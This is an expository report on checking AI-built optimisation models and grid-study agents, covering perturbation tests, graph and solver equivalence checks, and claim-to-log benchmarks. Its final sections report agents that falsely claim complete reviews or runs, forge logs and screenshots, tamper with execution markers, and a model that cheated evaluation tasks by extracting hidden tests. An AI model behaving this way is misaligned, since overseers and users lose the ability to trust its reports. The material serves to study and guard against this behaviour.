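However, the figures count only wrong objective values, and a faulty model can also produce the right one. For *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts label 6,292 optimisation models written by language models. For the language model with the highest rate, 31.1% of the outputs with the right objective value still contained a modelling error. Wu and colleagues found far fewer, 4 out of 359 (1.1%). In one of the four, the generated model had altered some links in a network, but the best path and its bandwidth of 84 stayed the same. The *OptArgus* experts worked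 from a list of 83 types of error, which may have led them to count faults that other reviewers would let pass.

### Changing a number and solving again

Lian and colleagues' system, ReLoop, relies on the idea that if a constraint is in the model, an extreme change to its number should change the best cost. A language model first lists the constraints and costs that the problem description calls for, and the number that governs each. ReLoop then multiplies a capacity by 0.001, or a demand by 100, and solves the model again.

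If the cost changes by less than 5%, ReLoop warns that the constraint is probably missing, and a language model tries to repair the code. ReLoop records a change of 5% to 30% as uncertain and takes no action. A larger change, or an infeasible model, counts as a pass.

In the two-plant example, the planner wanted to cap the route from plant 2 to customer 2 at 5 units. The table shows what happens to the correct edit and three wrong ones when we change the number in the edit to zero. (ReLoop would use 0.005 instead of zero, which makes almost no difference.)

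| Model edit | Cost | Cost with the number at zero | Change | ReLoop's classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap plant 2 to customer 2 at 5 (correct) | 184 | 199 | 8% | Uncertain |
| Cap plant 2 to customer 1 at 5 (wrong route) | 162 | 162 | 0% | Warning |
| Cut customer 2's demand to 5 (wrong quantity) | 122 | 102 | 16% | Uncertain |
| Cap plant 2 to customer 2 at 50 (typing error) | 162 | 199 | 23% | Uncertain |

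ReLoop catches the wrong route because plant 2 ships nothing to customer 1, so tightening the cap there has no effect. It misses the other two errors. When the model cuts the demand instead, tightening the supposed cap lowers the cost. Tightening a real cap can never do that, but ReLoop measures only the size of the change, not its direction. With the typing error, the constraint is present and responds normally. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't find numbers of the wrong size.

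ReLoop might not correct even the wrong-route edit. It undoes any repair that changes the objective value by more than 4%, because a language model can damage a correct model while trying to fix it. Moving the cap to the correct route raises the cost from 162 to 184, or 14%. Under the published rules, ReLoop would therefore restore the faulty model and return it with the warning attached, which is still useful if someone reads the warning.

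### Where ReLoop's gains came from

ReLoop raised the share of retail problems that Claude Opus 4.6 solved correctly from 22.6% to 31.1%. The whole gain came from a more structured prompt, which has the language model restate the problem, write the mathematics, write the code and then compare the code with the description. The perturbation tests added nothing. Lian and colleagues explain that most of the remaining errors were consistent but mistaken formulations of the whole problem, and optimisation models with such errors still respond plausibly when a number changes.

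The tests helped more on MAMO-ComplexLP, a set of 203 shorter problems where errors tend to affect a single constraint or cost, raising Claude's score from 75.4% to 79.8%. The repairs corrected 11 models and broke two that had been right. The 4% rule can't prevent all such damage, since an answer can become wrong without changing that much.

ReLoop also made silent errors more common on the retail problems. It raised the share of problems for which Claude's code produced a feasible solution from 72.1% to 100%. Subtracting the correct answers shows that the share with a plausible but wrong answer also rose, from 49.5% to 68.9%. Many attempts that used to crash now ran and gave a wrong result. This is worse for a planner, because after a crash she knows that she has no answer.

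These results are all from February 2026. Newer language models may make fewer errors, or different ones, so it is hard to predict how much the tests would help today.

### A correct constraint that changes nothing

Suppose the planner had asked for a cap of 5 on the route from plant 2 to customer 1. The second edit in the table would then be correct, but the costs would still be 162 and 162, so ReLoop would issue the same warning and try to repair a correct model. The model, the solver runs and the costs are identical in both cases and only the planner's request differs, so no test that looks at costs alone can tell the correct edit from the wrong one.

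The false alarm occurs when a constraint makes no difference even at its extreme value. A cap of 20 on the route to customer 2 has no effect, since only 15 units travel on it, but tightening it to zero raises the cost to 199, so it causes no false alarm.

Li and Hai found that this happens often. They programmed their own version of ReLoop's test, and it flagged 54.9% of correct models. Their alternative is to test only for responses that a correct model can't produce. In the two-plant model, for example:

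- Tightening a cap can't lower the minimum cost.
- If every customer orders nothing, the cost must be zero.
- If customers 1 and 3 swap all their data (order sizes and shipping costs), the minimum cost must stay the same.

A model that fails one of these tests is certainly wrong. The tests flagged none of the correct models. They would catch the cut in customer 2's demand, because the cost falls from 122 to 102.

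Avoiding false alarms lets more errors go undetected. Li and Hai's tests caught 56.1% of the core formulation errors in their experiments. The tests would probably miss the wrong-route edit, because the cost stays at 162 and so doesn't move in a forbidden direction. Li and Hai never claim that passing the tests means a model is correct.

Their guarantee also assumes that the software has the right role for each number, such as capacity, requirement or cost. In practice, a language model has to extract these roles from the text. Li and Hai reviewed every flagged model whose objective value was correct and traced only 23.2% of the flags to genuine defects in the model's structure. An extra consistency check removed most of the noise from faulty extraction.

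### A wrong model with the right cost

Now suppose an agent accidentally deletes plant 2's supply limit of 45 from the original model. The cost is still 162, because plant 2 ships only 33 units. If customer 3's order later rises from 18 to 33, the faulty model has plant 2 ship 48 units and gives a cost of 207. The correct model has to move three of those units to plant 1 and gives a cost of 213.

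*ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this possibility to criticise research that grades models by their objective value on a single dataset.

A perturbation test can expose this fault. If we cut plant 2's supply to almost nothing, the correct model becomes infeasible because plant 1 can't serve everyone alone. The faulty model still gives 162, so ReLoop issues a warning. A planner who checked the whole plan, including its cost and shipments, would find nothing wrong, because today's plan is fine. In their own tests, Li and Hai's method caught 40.4% of faulty models whose objective value was correct.

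ORGEval compares the structure of two models without solving either. It represents each model as a graph, with one node for every variable and one for every constraint. A link joins a variable to each constraint that contains it, and carries the variable's coefficient in that constraint. Two models count as equivalent if their graphs match, ignoring names and order. A model without plant 2's supply limit has one node too few, so the comparison fails immediately.

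Matching large graphs is difficult in general. ORGEval uses a fast procedure, the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, which repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels and then compares the labels in the two graphs. The test can wrongly report a match, so ORGEval also checks whether the graphs meet a condition under which the test is reliable. Wang and colleagues got the same result for every random set of numbers they tried.

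ORGEval's comparison is so strict that adding a redundant constraint makes a model count as different, even if it allows exactly the same plans. A greater obstacle is that ORGEval needs a correct model to compare with, which the designer of a set of test problems has but a planner with a new request does not.

Edits to a validated model are easier to check, because most of the model should stay the same. Software can compare the model before and after the edit and report every difference, which would expose the deleted supply limit. The wrong-route edit would still look harmless, because the planner asked for one limit on one route and the comparison would show one limit added to one route.

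### Trying the plans from one model in the other

The original model can also test the new plan. A truck shortage only removes options, so every plan the edited model allows should also be feasible in the original. After the agent cuts customer 2's demand, its plan delivers only 5 of the 15 units that customer needs. That plan is infeasible in the original model, so the check finds the error without anyone knowing the correct cost.

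It still misses the overly strict edit that closes the route. To catch that edit, we take a plan that satisfies the original model and the new cap, such as one that ships exactly 5 units on the route, and test it against the edited model. The edited model rules out this plan, so the edit is too strict.

If a request adds options, such as a night shift at plant 1, the edited model should allow every old plan and some new ones. The right test therefore depends on the kind of change the planner asked for, so the software needs that information first.

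Trying a few plans can miss an error that affects only other plans. *ORSMT* describes a more thorough method, in which a solver for logical formulas searches for a plan that only one of the two models allows. If none exists, the models allow exactly the same plans. If there is one, the software returns it as a counterexample. A second search looks for two plans that the models rank differently, which reveals errors in the objective.

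The system was designed to compare a written formulation with the code that implements it, but the same search could compare an edited model with the original plus the requested change. The system handles linear models with fixed data, including those with whole-number variables. When it can't match the decision variables of the two models, it leaves the result undecided.

The developers compared repairs based on these proofs with two other methods on 1,905 outputs where the formulation and code disagreed. Their method gave a correct answer and a matching formulation for 50.9% of the outputs, compared with 44.8% for ReLoop and 49.4% for *Opt-Verifier*, which has a language model review both the structure of a model and its solutions. A mathematical proof was therefore only slightly more useful for repair than a language model's review, even in the developers' own test. A proof that the formulation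 and code disagree also doesn't show which of them matches what the user wanted.

### Language models as auditors

OptArgus compares the problem description, the written formulation and the code. One agent, the conductor, decides which parts of a case need attention. Four specialists examine the objective, the variables, the constraints and the code implementation, and can review each other's findings. The system then ranks the suspected errors and writes a short report.

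The specialists work from a list of 83 types of error: 18 for the objective, 18 for variables, 31 for constraints and 16 for implementation. A constraint error might turn "exactly two" into "at most two". An implementation error might be a constraint that is in the formulation but missing from the code.

This three-way comparison could help a developer tell whether the wrong-route edit came from a coding error or a misread request. The implementation specialist should detect a coding error because the code doesn't match the formulation, and the constraint specialist should detect a misreading because the formulation doesn't match the planner's words.

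The researchers tested OptArgus against a single agent that reviewed everything in one pass. On 484 correct models, OptArgus raised fewer false alarms. On 1,266 models with planted errors, it more often ranked the actual error first when there was only one. It was also better at detecting errors in the 6,292 models that language models had written, and its reports were shorter. The results support dividing the review among specialists, but the comparison was with the researchers' own single agent, so the results don't show how OptArgus compares with a careful human reviewer or with perturbation tests.

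Li and Hai object to this approach because it relies on one language model to certify the work of another. The reviewing model may make the same mistake about the request as the model that wrote the code. *SAC-Opt* makes the comparison more explicit by reconstructing the requirements from the finished code and comparing them with the original ones. It then corrects only the parts that don't match. This improved accuracy by 7.7% on average over seven data sets. The reconstructed requirements could also let a planner read what the code does in her own terms, if the reconstruction is accurate.

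### Should automatic checks replace human readers?

The case for replacing human readers with automatic checks is fairly strong. OptiRepair's rationality checks can only show that a plan looks sensible for a supply chain, whereas the methods in this section can find faults in the model itself, including faults that don't affect today's plan. Li and Hai's full audit takes about 25 solver calls of a few milliseconds each on their test problems, so a company could run it after every edit. Nobody could read a model with half a million variables that often. People also make mistakes, and the audit found errors in the labels and annotations of public test sets. If software can prove that an edited model allows exactly the right plans, a human reader would add little by reading the constraints.

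But all these methods need access to the agent's intermediate work. ReLoop has to change a number in the code and run the code again, which is easiest if the code reads its numbers from a separate table. ORSMT needs the model the code creates in the solver, and OptArgus needs the written formulation as well. None of these methods can run if an agent returns only a cost and two sentences of explanation. Automatic checking is therefore a reason to store the model edits and solver inputs, even if a company never intends to have people read them.

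The checks also need a reliable statement of what the user wanted. Across 3,034 problems and six sizes of language model, ORSMT's repairs raised the share of outputs whose code matched their formulation from 43.2% to 88.2%. But only 40.2% of outputs had both a match and the correct answer. In another 48%, the code matched the formulation but the answer was wrong.

A language model can write the statement of intent, but it may make the same mistake there as in the edit. In ReLoop, the language model that wrote the code also lists the constraints to test for, and Lian and colleagues warn that the two steps may fail together. If the language model reads "customer 2" as "customer 1", it can write the wrong requirement and an edit that satisfies it, and a proof would then confirm that the two match.

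The planner could confirm the requirement instead of the edit. For the truck shortage, this saves her almost no reading, because "plant 2 to customer 2: at most 5 units" is about as long as the patch. It would help more with the Cornell exam model, which has two entries for the number of students that a pair of blocks share. A registrar could confirm that 120 more students take exams in both blocks without knowing how the model stores its data, and software could prove that the edit changed both entries.

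Some requests have more than one reasonable meaning, such as the café's request for exclusive use of a roastery. Software can show that the two meanings produce different models, but only the planner can choose between the meanings.

Li and Hai leave open whether, after a warning, the software should generate a new model, repair the old one or call in a person. If warnings also appear on half of all correct models, as with their version of ReLoop's test, planners will probably start to ignore them. Li and Hai's own tests would interrupt planners less often, and the warnings are specific enough to act on. One warning, for example, is that raising the budget from 200 to 401 worsened the result from 3,540 to 3,890. A planner who has never seen a constraint can see that something is wrong there, and a developer knows which number to trace through the model.

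## Power-grid studies: tying each claim to a solver run

The checks in the previous section examine one optimisation model at a time, but a power-grid study can involve hundreds of solver runs. Its conclusion, for example that the grid can survive the loss of any line, depends on both which runs the agent carried out and whether each was correct. Several research groups have therefore tried to link every claim in an agent's report to a run that supports it.

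Engineers model a grid as buses (connection points such as substations) joined by branches (lines and transformers). A power-flow calculation takes demand and generator output as given and works out the voltage at each bus and the power on each branch. Optimal power flow is an optimisation model that chooses generator output, usually to minimise cost, while keeping voltages and flows within limits. Contingency analysis simulates the loss of components and checks whether the rest of the grid stays within limits. Engineers call the loss of one component N-1 and the loss of two N-2.

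### GridMind: solvers compute every number

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype whose design is typical of grid agents. The language model interprets the request, plans the steps and calls a small set of functions, such as solving optimal power flow for a standard test network or changing the demand at a bus. Conventional solvers do all the calculations. Each function returns a record with named fields, such as cost, generator output and voltages, and every figure in the answer should match one of these fields. The software also keeps a list of changes to the network, so a reader can tell which version of the grid a result refers to.

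In one published run, a user asks for the optimal power flow of a 118-bus test network, and the solver converges at the first attempt. The agent reports a demand of 4,242 MW and a total generation of 3,868 MW, a shortfall of 374 MW. This is physically impossible, because generators have to cover demand plus line losses. Jin and colleagues write that the software validates the power balance before the agent interprets a solution, but this result passed with a quality score of 7.2 out of 10.

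The agent did at least point out the gap and suggest that the total might leave something out. It may well have been right, because the paper lists 54 generators for this network and the log includes only 53. A reader can trace the 3,868 MW to a stored result, but wouldn't learn from the trace that the figure may be missing a generator.

A second run on the same network has a more serious problem. The agent simulates all 186 single outages and reports that none of them overloads a branch. In the outages it describes in detail, the highest loading is about 4.5% of the limit. Loadings this low suggest that the limits in the data were placeholders, far above what real lines can carry. The paper's results table gives a maximum overload of 137% for five of the six language models tested on this network and 165% for the sixth, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The agent nevertheless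 advises the user to invest in voltage equipment "rather than new lines, since thermal headroom is ample". This advice is based on a solver run, which did compute the 4.5%, but it is reliable only if the limits in the file are realistic.

### Grid-Orch and PFAgent: what happens after a failed run

*Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) describes an agent for distribution grids, the local networks that deliver electricity to customers. The language model can call 36 functions but, as with the fixed tools for school start times, can't write code. Each function specifies the type of input it accepts, and the software rejects a malformed call before it reaches the simulator. The error message includes a hint, such as to load the circuit first, so the model can correct the mistake. A panel above each answer lists the functions called, their inputs and the simulator's raw output. On a 123-bus network,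 the agent found all 28 buses with low voltage, and the values matched those from a hand-written script.

The match is expected, since both routes run the same simulator. Liu and colleagues add that it depends on the agent choosing the right circuit, parameters and sequence of steps. They warn that the agent may pick a related but wrong tool, or fill in a value the user never gave.

An example from Grid-Orch shows how easily an answer can mislead even when every number in the panel is correct. An engineer asks what would happen if a 2 MW solar plant were connected at bus 675. She doesn't specify customer demand, which matters because solar power raises voltages most when local demand is low. Grid-Orch gives every customer a default residential profile at the start of a session, and unless the answer mentions this default, she may not realise that the result depends on it. The check for voltage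 violations also uses one combined value for the three phases at each bus, so it could miss a violation on a single phase.

*PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead has the language model write Python code for a power-flow simulator. If the code crashes, the user can click a button that sends the code, the error and the conversation to a second language model for repair. The software runs the repaired code and repeats the process until the code finishes without an error or the retry limit is reached. If the repair fails, the user sees the best attempt and the remaining error. The session log keeps the whole history.

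In the paper's example, the code tries to load a 39-bus network from a file that doesn't exist. The repair model loads the simulator's built-in copy of the network instead. The agent then reports that the voltage at bus 15 is 0.9782 of its nominal value and that "local validation" has passed, which means only that the code ran. If the user had wanted a modified version of the network, this voltage would be for the wrong grid. The paper describes confusion between built-in and uploaded networks as one of the most common causes of errors in such code.

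The interface notifies the user of the switch to a built-in network, so she can object. A log that kept only the last, successful script would contain nothing suspicious, because loading a built-in network is normal.

She and colleagues report that the pass rate on 164 test conversations rose from 61% to 100% after they added rules based on earlier failures. This is weak evidence of reliability on new requests, because the rules came from failures on the same conversations, and nearly all of those failures were valid commands that the scoring software didn't recognise.

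### Naming a dangerous outage and confirming it

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, June 2026) is a test that scores an agent's claims against the runs in its log. In the pilot, an agent has to find the most severe double outages in a 39-bus network with 46 branches and submit a ranked list of up to 20.

The grid's 46 branches form 1,035 possible pairs, but the agent may simulate only 80 of them. It can use two quick ranking tools to decide which pairs to try. One ranks pairs by how heavily loaded their branches are before the outage, and the other estimates how power would shift to other branches afterwards. Only a run of the validation tool counts as evidence, not a ranking. After the agent submits its list, a hidden evaluator that has simulated every pair scores it.

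Severity here means the total overload on the remaining branches, plus a penalty if the outage splits the grid. Write O for the 20 worst outages, D for those the agent submitted and V for those it validated. The main measures are:

- **Submitted recall**, |D ∩ O| / 20: the share of the worst outages that are on the agent's list, whether or not it ran them.
- **Evidence-backed recall**, |D ∩ V ∩ O| / 20: the share that the agent both submitted and ran.
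- **Found recall**, |V ∩ O| / 20: the share that it ran, whether or not it submitted them.
- **Evidence rate**, |D ∩ V| / |D|: the share of the agent's list that it ran.

Suppose an agent's list contains 10 of the worst 20 outages, and it has run 6 of those 10. It has also run 3 more of the worst 20 but left them off the list. Its submitted recall is 10/20 = 0.5, its evidence-backed recall is 6/20 = 0.3, and its found recall is 9/20 = 0.45.

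Mylonas and colleagues also define a false-safe rate, the share of dangerous outages that the agent did not both run and submit. They label the most severe 5% of outages, 52 in all, as dangerous. The name is misleading in this pilot because an agent can list only 20 outages, so even a perfect one would miss 32 of the 52 and have a false-safe rate of 62% without having called anything safe. The published results omit this measure.

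The researchers ran four language models, and several simple scripts for comparison, on eight versions of the network, each with different demand and generation. The table shows averages.

| Agent | Validation runs used | Found recall | Evidence-backed recall | Submitted a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script: most heavily loaded branches | 80 | 51.9% | 51.9% | Always |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30.0% | 30.0% | Always |
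| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8.1% | 8.1% | Always |
| Script: random choice | 80 | 7.9% | 7.9% | Always |
| Command-R | 19 | 13.1% | 1.9% | 1 run in 8 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 1.3% | 1.3% | Always |
| Script: best-connected branches | 80 | 0% | 0% | Always |
| Script: heavily loaded branches, no validation | 0 | 0% | 0% | Always |

Every language model did worse than a simple script that tries the most heavily loaded branches. GPT-5.5 came closest, but its results varied a lot between versions of the network.

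Qwen3.5 followed the procedure perfectly, using all 80 runs, repeating none, and submitting only outages it had run. But it found barely more of the worst outages than random choice did. Its scores match those of a script that runs the top candidates from the second ranking tool, which was a poor guide on this network. The script that chose the best-connected branches did even worse. It had also run every outage on its list, but none was among the worst 20.

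Command-R failed in a different way. Over the eight versions, it ran about 21 of the 160 worst outages, a better rate than Qwen3.5's. But it submitted a list only once, and that list contained three of them. The other 18 or so were only in the log, so anyone who read just the reports would have missed them.

### What an answer-only score would have missed

The pilot supports Mylonas and colleagues' conclusion that scoring only the answers is insufficient, but less strongly than they suggest. Every list that a language model submitted had an evidence rate of 100%, so submitted recall and evidence-backed recall were the same for all four. A score based on the lists alone would have ranked them in the same order.

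A score based on the lists would not have shown why the models scored low, which matters to a developer. Command-R needs a reminder to submit, or software that builds a list from its validated runs. Mistral-Nemo stopped after using about a third of its budget, and Qwen3.5 needs a better way of choosing what to run. Such a score also would not have shown that no language model tried to reduce the danger, although the agents had a tool for adjusting the generators in advance. A script that used this tool lowered the average severity of the worst 20 outages by 7.7%.

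The evidence requirement made a real difference only for the script that submits without validation, included to show what unsupported reporting looks like. It takes its 20 outages from the same ranking as the best script, so its list could contain up to 51.9% of the worst outages, but its evidence-backed recall is zero. Zero is a fair score because an operator who receives the list can't tell which outages belong on it without running the cases herself.

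The pilot is small, and its simplified power-flow calculation leaves out voltages. The limit of 80 runs is also artificial, since a computer could easily simulate all 1,035 outages. The limit is meant to reflect larger grids, where a complete search may be impractical because a grid with 10,000 branches has about 50 million pairs of branches. Newer language models than these four may choose their runs better.

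### Does a call log make an agent trustworthy?

There is good evidence that calling a solver makes answers more accurate. *VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) tested seven language models on 150 multiple-choice questions about a small distribution grid. The models answered 41.3% to 49.3% of the questions correctly without a solver and 97.3% to 100% with one.

Only eight of the 1,050 answers given with solver access were wrong. In one case, the language model hadn't called any tool, which would be easy to see in the log. The other seven came after a successful run. Tripathi and colleagues give examples such as calculating the loss on a branch from the flow at only one end. Finding such a mistake would require a log of the calculation after the solver run, as well as the run itself. The questions specified the grid, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would choose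 the right one.

A stricter rule is to check the report against the solver before anyone reads it. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, propose that an agent should report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passes explicit checks. The checks cover whether the solution respects the grid's limits and whether the number in the text matches the tool's output. If a check fails, the agent should report the failure instead of an answer. Rojas and colleagues apply the same principle when scoring their GridDebugAgent, which tries to repair networks with voltage violations or overloads. They judge each repair by solving the final network again, regardless of what the agent reports. The agent repaired 17 of 39 cases.

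An example from these studies shows what this rule can miss. A user asks the agent to disconnect a line and report any violations. The solver returns voltages of 1.07 and 1.09 times nominal at buses 5 and 7, above the limit of 1.05. The agent lowers some generator settings, runs the solver again and finds no violations. It then tells the user that the line outage caused the high voltages.

Elsewhere in the paper, the intact 14-bus network has exactly the same voltages at the same two buses. If both examples use that network, as the matching voltages suggest, the problem existed before the outage. Both numbers in the agent's statement are correct and traceable, but the statement is about cause, and supporting it requires comparing two runs. The agent saved a copy of the intact network but didn't check its voltages. An operator who believed the agent might look for a weakness around the disconnected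 line, when the generator settings were already too high before the outage.

The claim that an outage is among the most dangerous requires even more runs, because it depends on all the outages the agent didn't report. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) describes agents that ranked line failures by their effect on cost and feasibility. If optimal power flow has no feasible solution after a line fails, the grid may be heading for a blackout, which is much worse than a rise in cost. The agents still prioritised cost because the prompt mentioned it first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed the fewest iterations of the four language models tested, but failed to identify a critical contingency. Its log could include every run it made and still contain no sign of an error.

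Software can easily detect some omissions. For N-1 studies, a program can compare the outages in the log with the list of components and report any that the agent skipped. It can also print the limits and demand assumptions at the top of the report, and flag a network on which no line carries more than 5% of its rating. Completeness is harder to establish for N-2 studies on large grids, where the agent has to skip most of the cases, but the report could state how many pairs of outages the agent ran and how it chose them.

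Catching other mistakes still requires someone who knows the subject. *AI Agents Executing an RMS and EMT Ride-Through Workflow* (2026) lists ten errors from a study of a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 buses. The agents' own checks caught two, an agent reported one itself, and another came to light when a researcher passed on a review of the agent's report. The researchers caught the other six themselves. In one of these, a shortcut to speed up the simulation produced a voltage collapse that wasn't real. A log entry for that run would have shown a genuine simulator result, and only someone who doubted that a lightly loaded grid would collapse had a reason to repeat it. The list of errors is drawn partly from the agents' logs, so the logs were useful to people who already knew what a plausible result looked like.

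### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

Transmission grid operators are likely to want both logs and human control. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that summaries be traceable to data and tool calls, and that a person validate critical actions. The European Union will legally require some of this for AI systems that count as high-risk.

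Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply. A safety component is, roughly, one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. An agent that control-room staff rely on to decide whether the grid can survive the next outage is much more likely to meet this definition than one that helps planners compare grid investments ten years ahead, which would probably fall outside it. Many tools fall between these two cases, and their classification depends on the use the provider intends. The Act also exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment.

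Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It does not require the records to link each claim to a solver run, so a company could comply with a log that makes it hard to tell which run supports which claim.

Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a reason for a grid agent to show the limits and demand assumptions it used, and any outages it skipped, next to its conclusion, because an operator can't interpret "no overloads" correctly without them.

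Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a grid operator, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system in use. The organisation must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If it controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A file with placeholder line ratings would be unlikely to meet this requirement.

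These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery.

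## Whether an agent's own account of its steps can be trusted

In the grid studies, researchers could compare an agent's claims with a log of its solver runs. Most users have only the agent's own account, and experiments from 2026 suggest that agents often overstate how much work they did.

### Three records of one request

Suppose the planner in the two-plant example asks for the minimum cost at every cap from 0 to 10 units on the route from plant 2 to customer 2. The agent solves the model for caps of 0, 1 and 2 and gets costs of 199, 196 and 193. Each extra unit seems to save 3, so the agent fills in the other eight figures by subtraction and reports that it solved the model eleven times.

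The agent's figures are correct up to a cap of 7. Beyond that, plant 1 can serve all of customer 1's demand, and raising the cap by one unit saves only 2. The agent reports 169 for a cap of 10, but the true minimum is 172.

The agent's account of this work lists eleven runs, but the execution record, kept by the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, lists only three, and the solver's output contains three costs. A planner who has only the account can't tell which figures the solver computed, but a program that compares the number of runs in the account and the execution record would find the discrepancy.

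This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone. A language model writes its account as it writes any other text, from the words in its prompt and the patterns it learned in training. It doesn't consult a log unless the software gives it one. If the software has summarised the earlier turns, as OptiCycle's does, the details may be missing. A plan from an early turn ("I'll solve the model for each cap") can then reappear in the final report as something the agent did.

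The account can also be wrong because the software did something other than what the agent asked, as in the OptiGuide notebook, where the new constraint never reached the solver. In other cases the software runs correctly but the agent misreads the result, as some agents did with the school timetables.

### Work that agents reported but did not do

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model, which had claimed to have run code when it had not. Newer models still make false claims like this. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often twelve of them do so. They gave coding agents five review jobs, such as vetting a collection of mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release, and used the tool calls to work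 out which files had reached the agent.

A file counted as covered if the agent had received even one line unique to it, yet agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. It didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and disclosed it in only 19.6%.

The researchers had planted defects in the files, so they could measure how many each agent missed. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

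These percentages don't apply directly to optimisation agents. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and an agent that solves a small model once has little to leave out. The risk is probably greatest in jobs with many similar steps, such as simulating 186 line outages or solving a model for eleven caps.

The experiment only compares the agent's claims with its tool calls, so it doesn't require judging what the agent intended. Smyth and colleagues suggest two possible causes, both in training. If a grader sees only a convincing report, a false claim to have finished earns the same reward as finishing and takes less work. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did what it reported, so it never learned to distinguish what it did from what it said it did. They didn't test either explanation,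 but OpenAI has attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but in 93.6% of their incomplete runs they still either claimed a full review or didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

Requiring agents to give parts of the job to subagents didn't solve the problem either. The agents covered more files, but still claimed that 50.3% of their incomplete reviews were complete.

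Some agents go further and produce false evidence. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, count 53 cases in which coding assistants forged evidence such as terminal logs, and 86 in which they claimed, without support, to have acted or investigated. One agent caused a crash, then invented a history of code changes that put the blame elsewhere. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes another that faked a screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that it had finished the job. A solver log that an agent pastes into its reply is therefore only the agent's claim, so the tool has to take the log from the solver.

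Files on disk aren't always safe evidence either. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) examines a trap in which a file has the same name as a module that a program needs, so the program may load the wrong one. One agent reported that the file had never run, although the audit recorded 19 executions. Others deleted or overwrote the marker that the file leaves when it runs. In another run the file never executed, but the agent happened to save its own report where the marker would have been. The researchers could establish what had happened because they kept separate file system logs. A company that wants to know which optimisation model the solver received should likewise save a copy of it using software outside the agent's control.

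### GPT-5.6 Sol and the three task lengths

A final result can mislead as much as a final report. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measuring length by how long skilled people take. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

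The estimate for Sol depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it had detected cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

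A run counted as cheating if the model improved its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Someone who saw only the final submissions and their scores would have reached the result in the last row of the table. A model that has extracted the expected answer can submit it without anything in the submission looking wrong. The difference between 11.3 hours and over 270 hours comes from what happened during the runs.

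METR considers none of the three figures robust. The standard method counts runs in which Sol cheated as failures, which may underestimate its ability because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the runs as successes credits Sol with work it didn't do and gives a figure far beyond the task lengths that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

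METR's post doesn't explain in detail how it detected the cheating. METR had described its method a year earlier in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). For tasks with no upper limit on scores, people inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. For tasks that could only be passed or failed, a second language model read the transcripts and flagged possible cheating. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed the flagged runs. On one set of runs, the methods found five real cases. Both caught two, the second language model alone caught two, and the score check alone caught one. METR concluded that it might be missing a significant amount of cheating. Later that year, METR (2025) also used keyword searches to find misbehaviour in a collection of 10,919 transcripts.

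CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives similar advice for reviewing transcripts. It found that language models reviewed more reliably when given the intended solution, and that several reviewers together were more consistent than one. It also has the reviewers list the message numbers of suspicious messages so that a person can find them quickly in a long transcript. Developers could review optimisation traces in much the same way, but they would not have the intended solution to a planner's new request.

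If a planner uses automatic checks, an agent can satisfy them in the wrong way. OptiRepair's agent passed its checks after lowering a holding cost that may have been correct, and the change was visible only in the list of edits.

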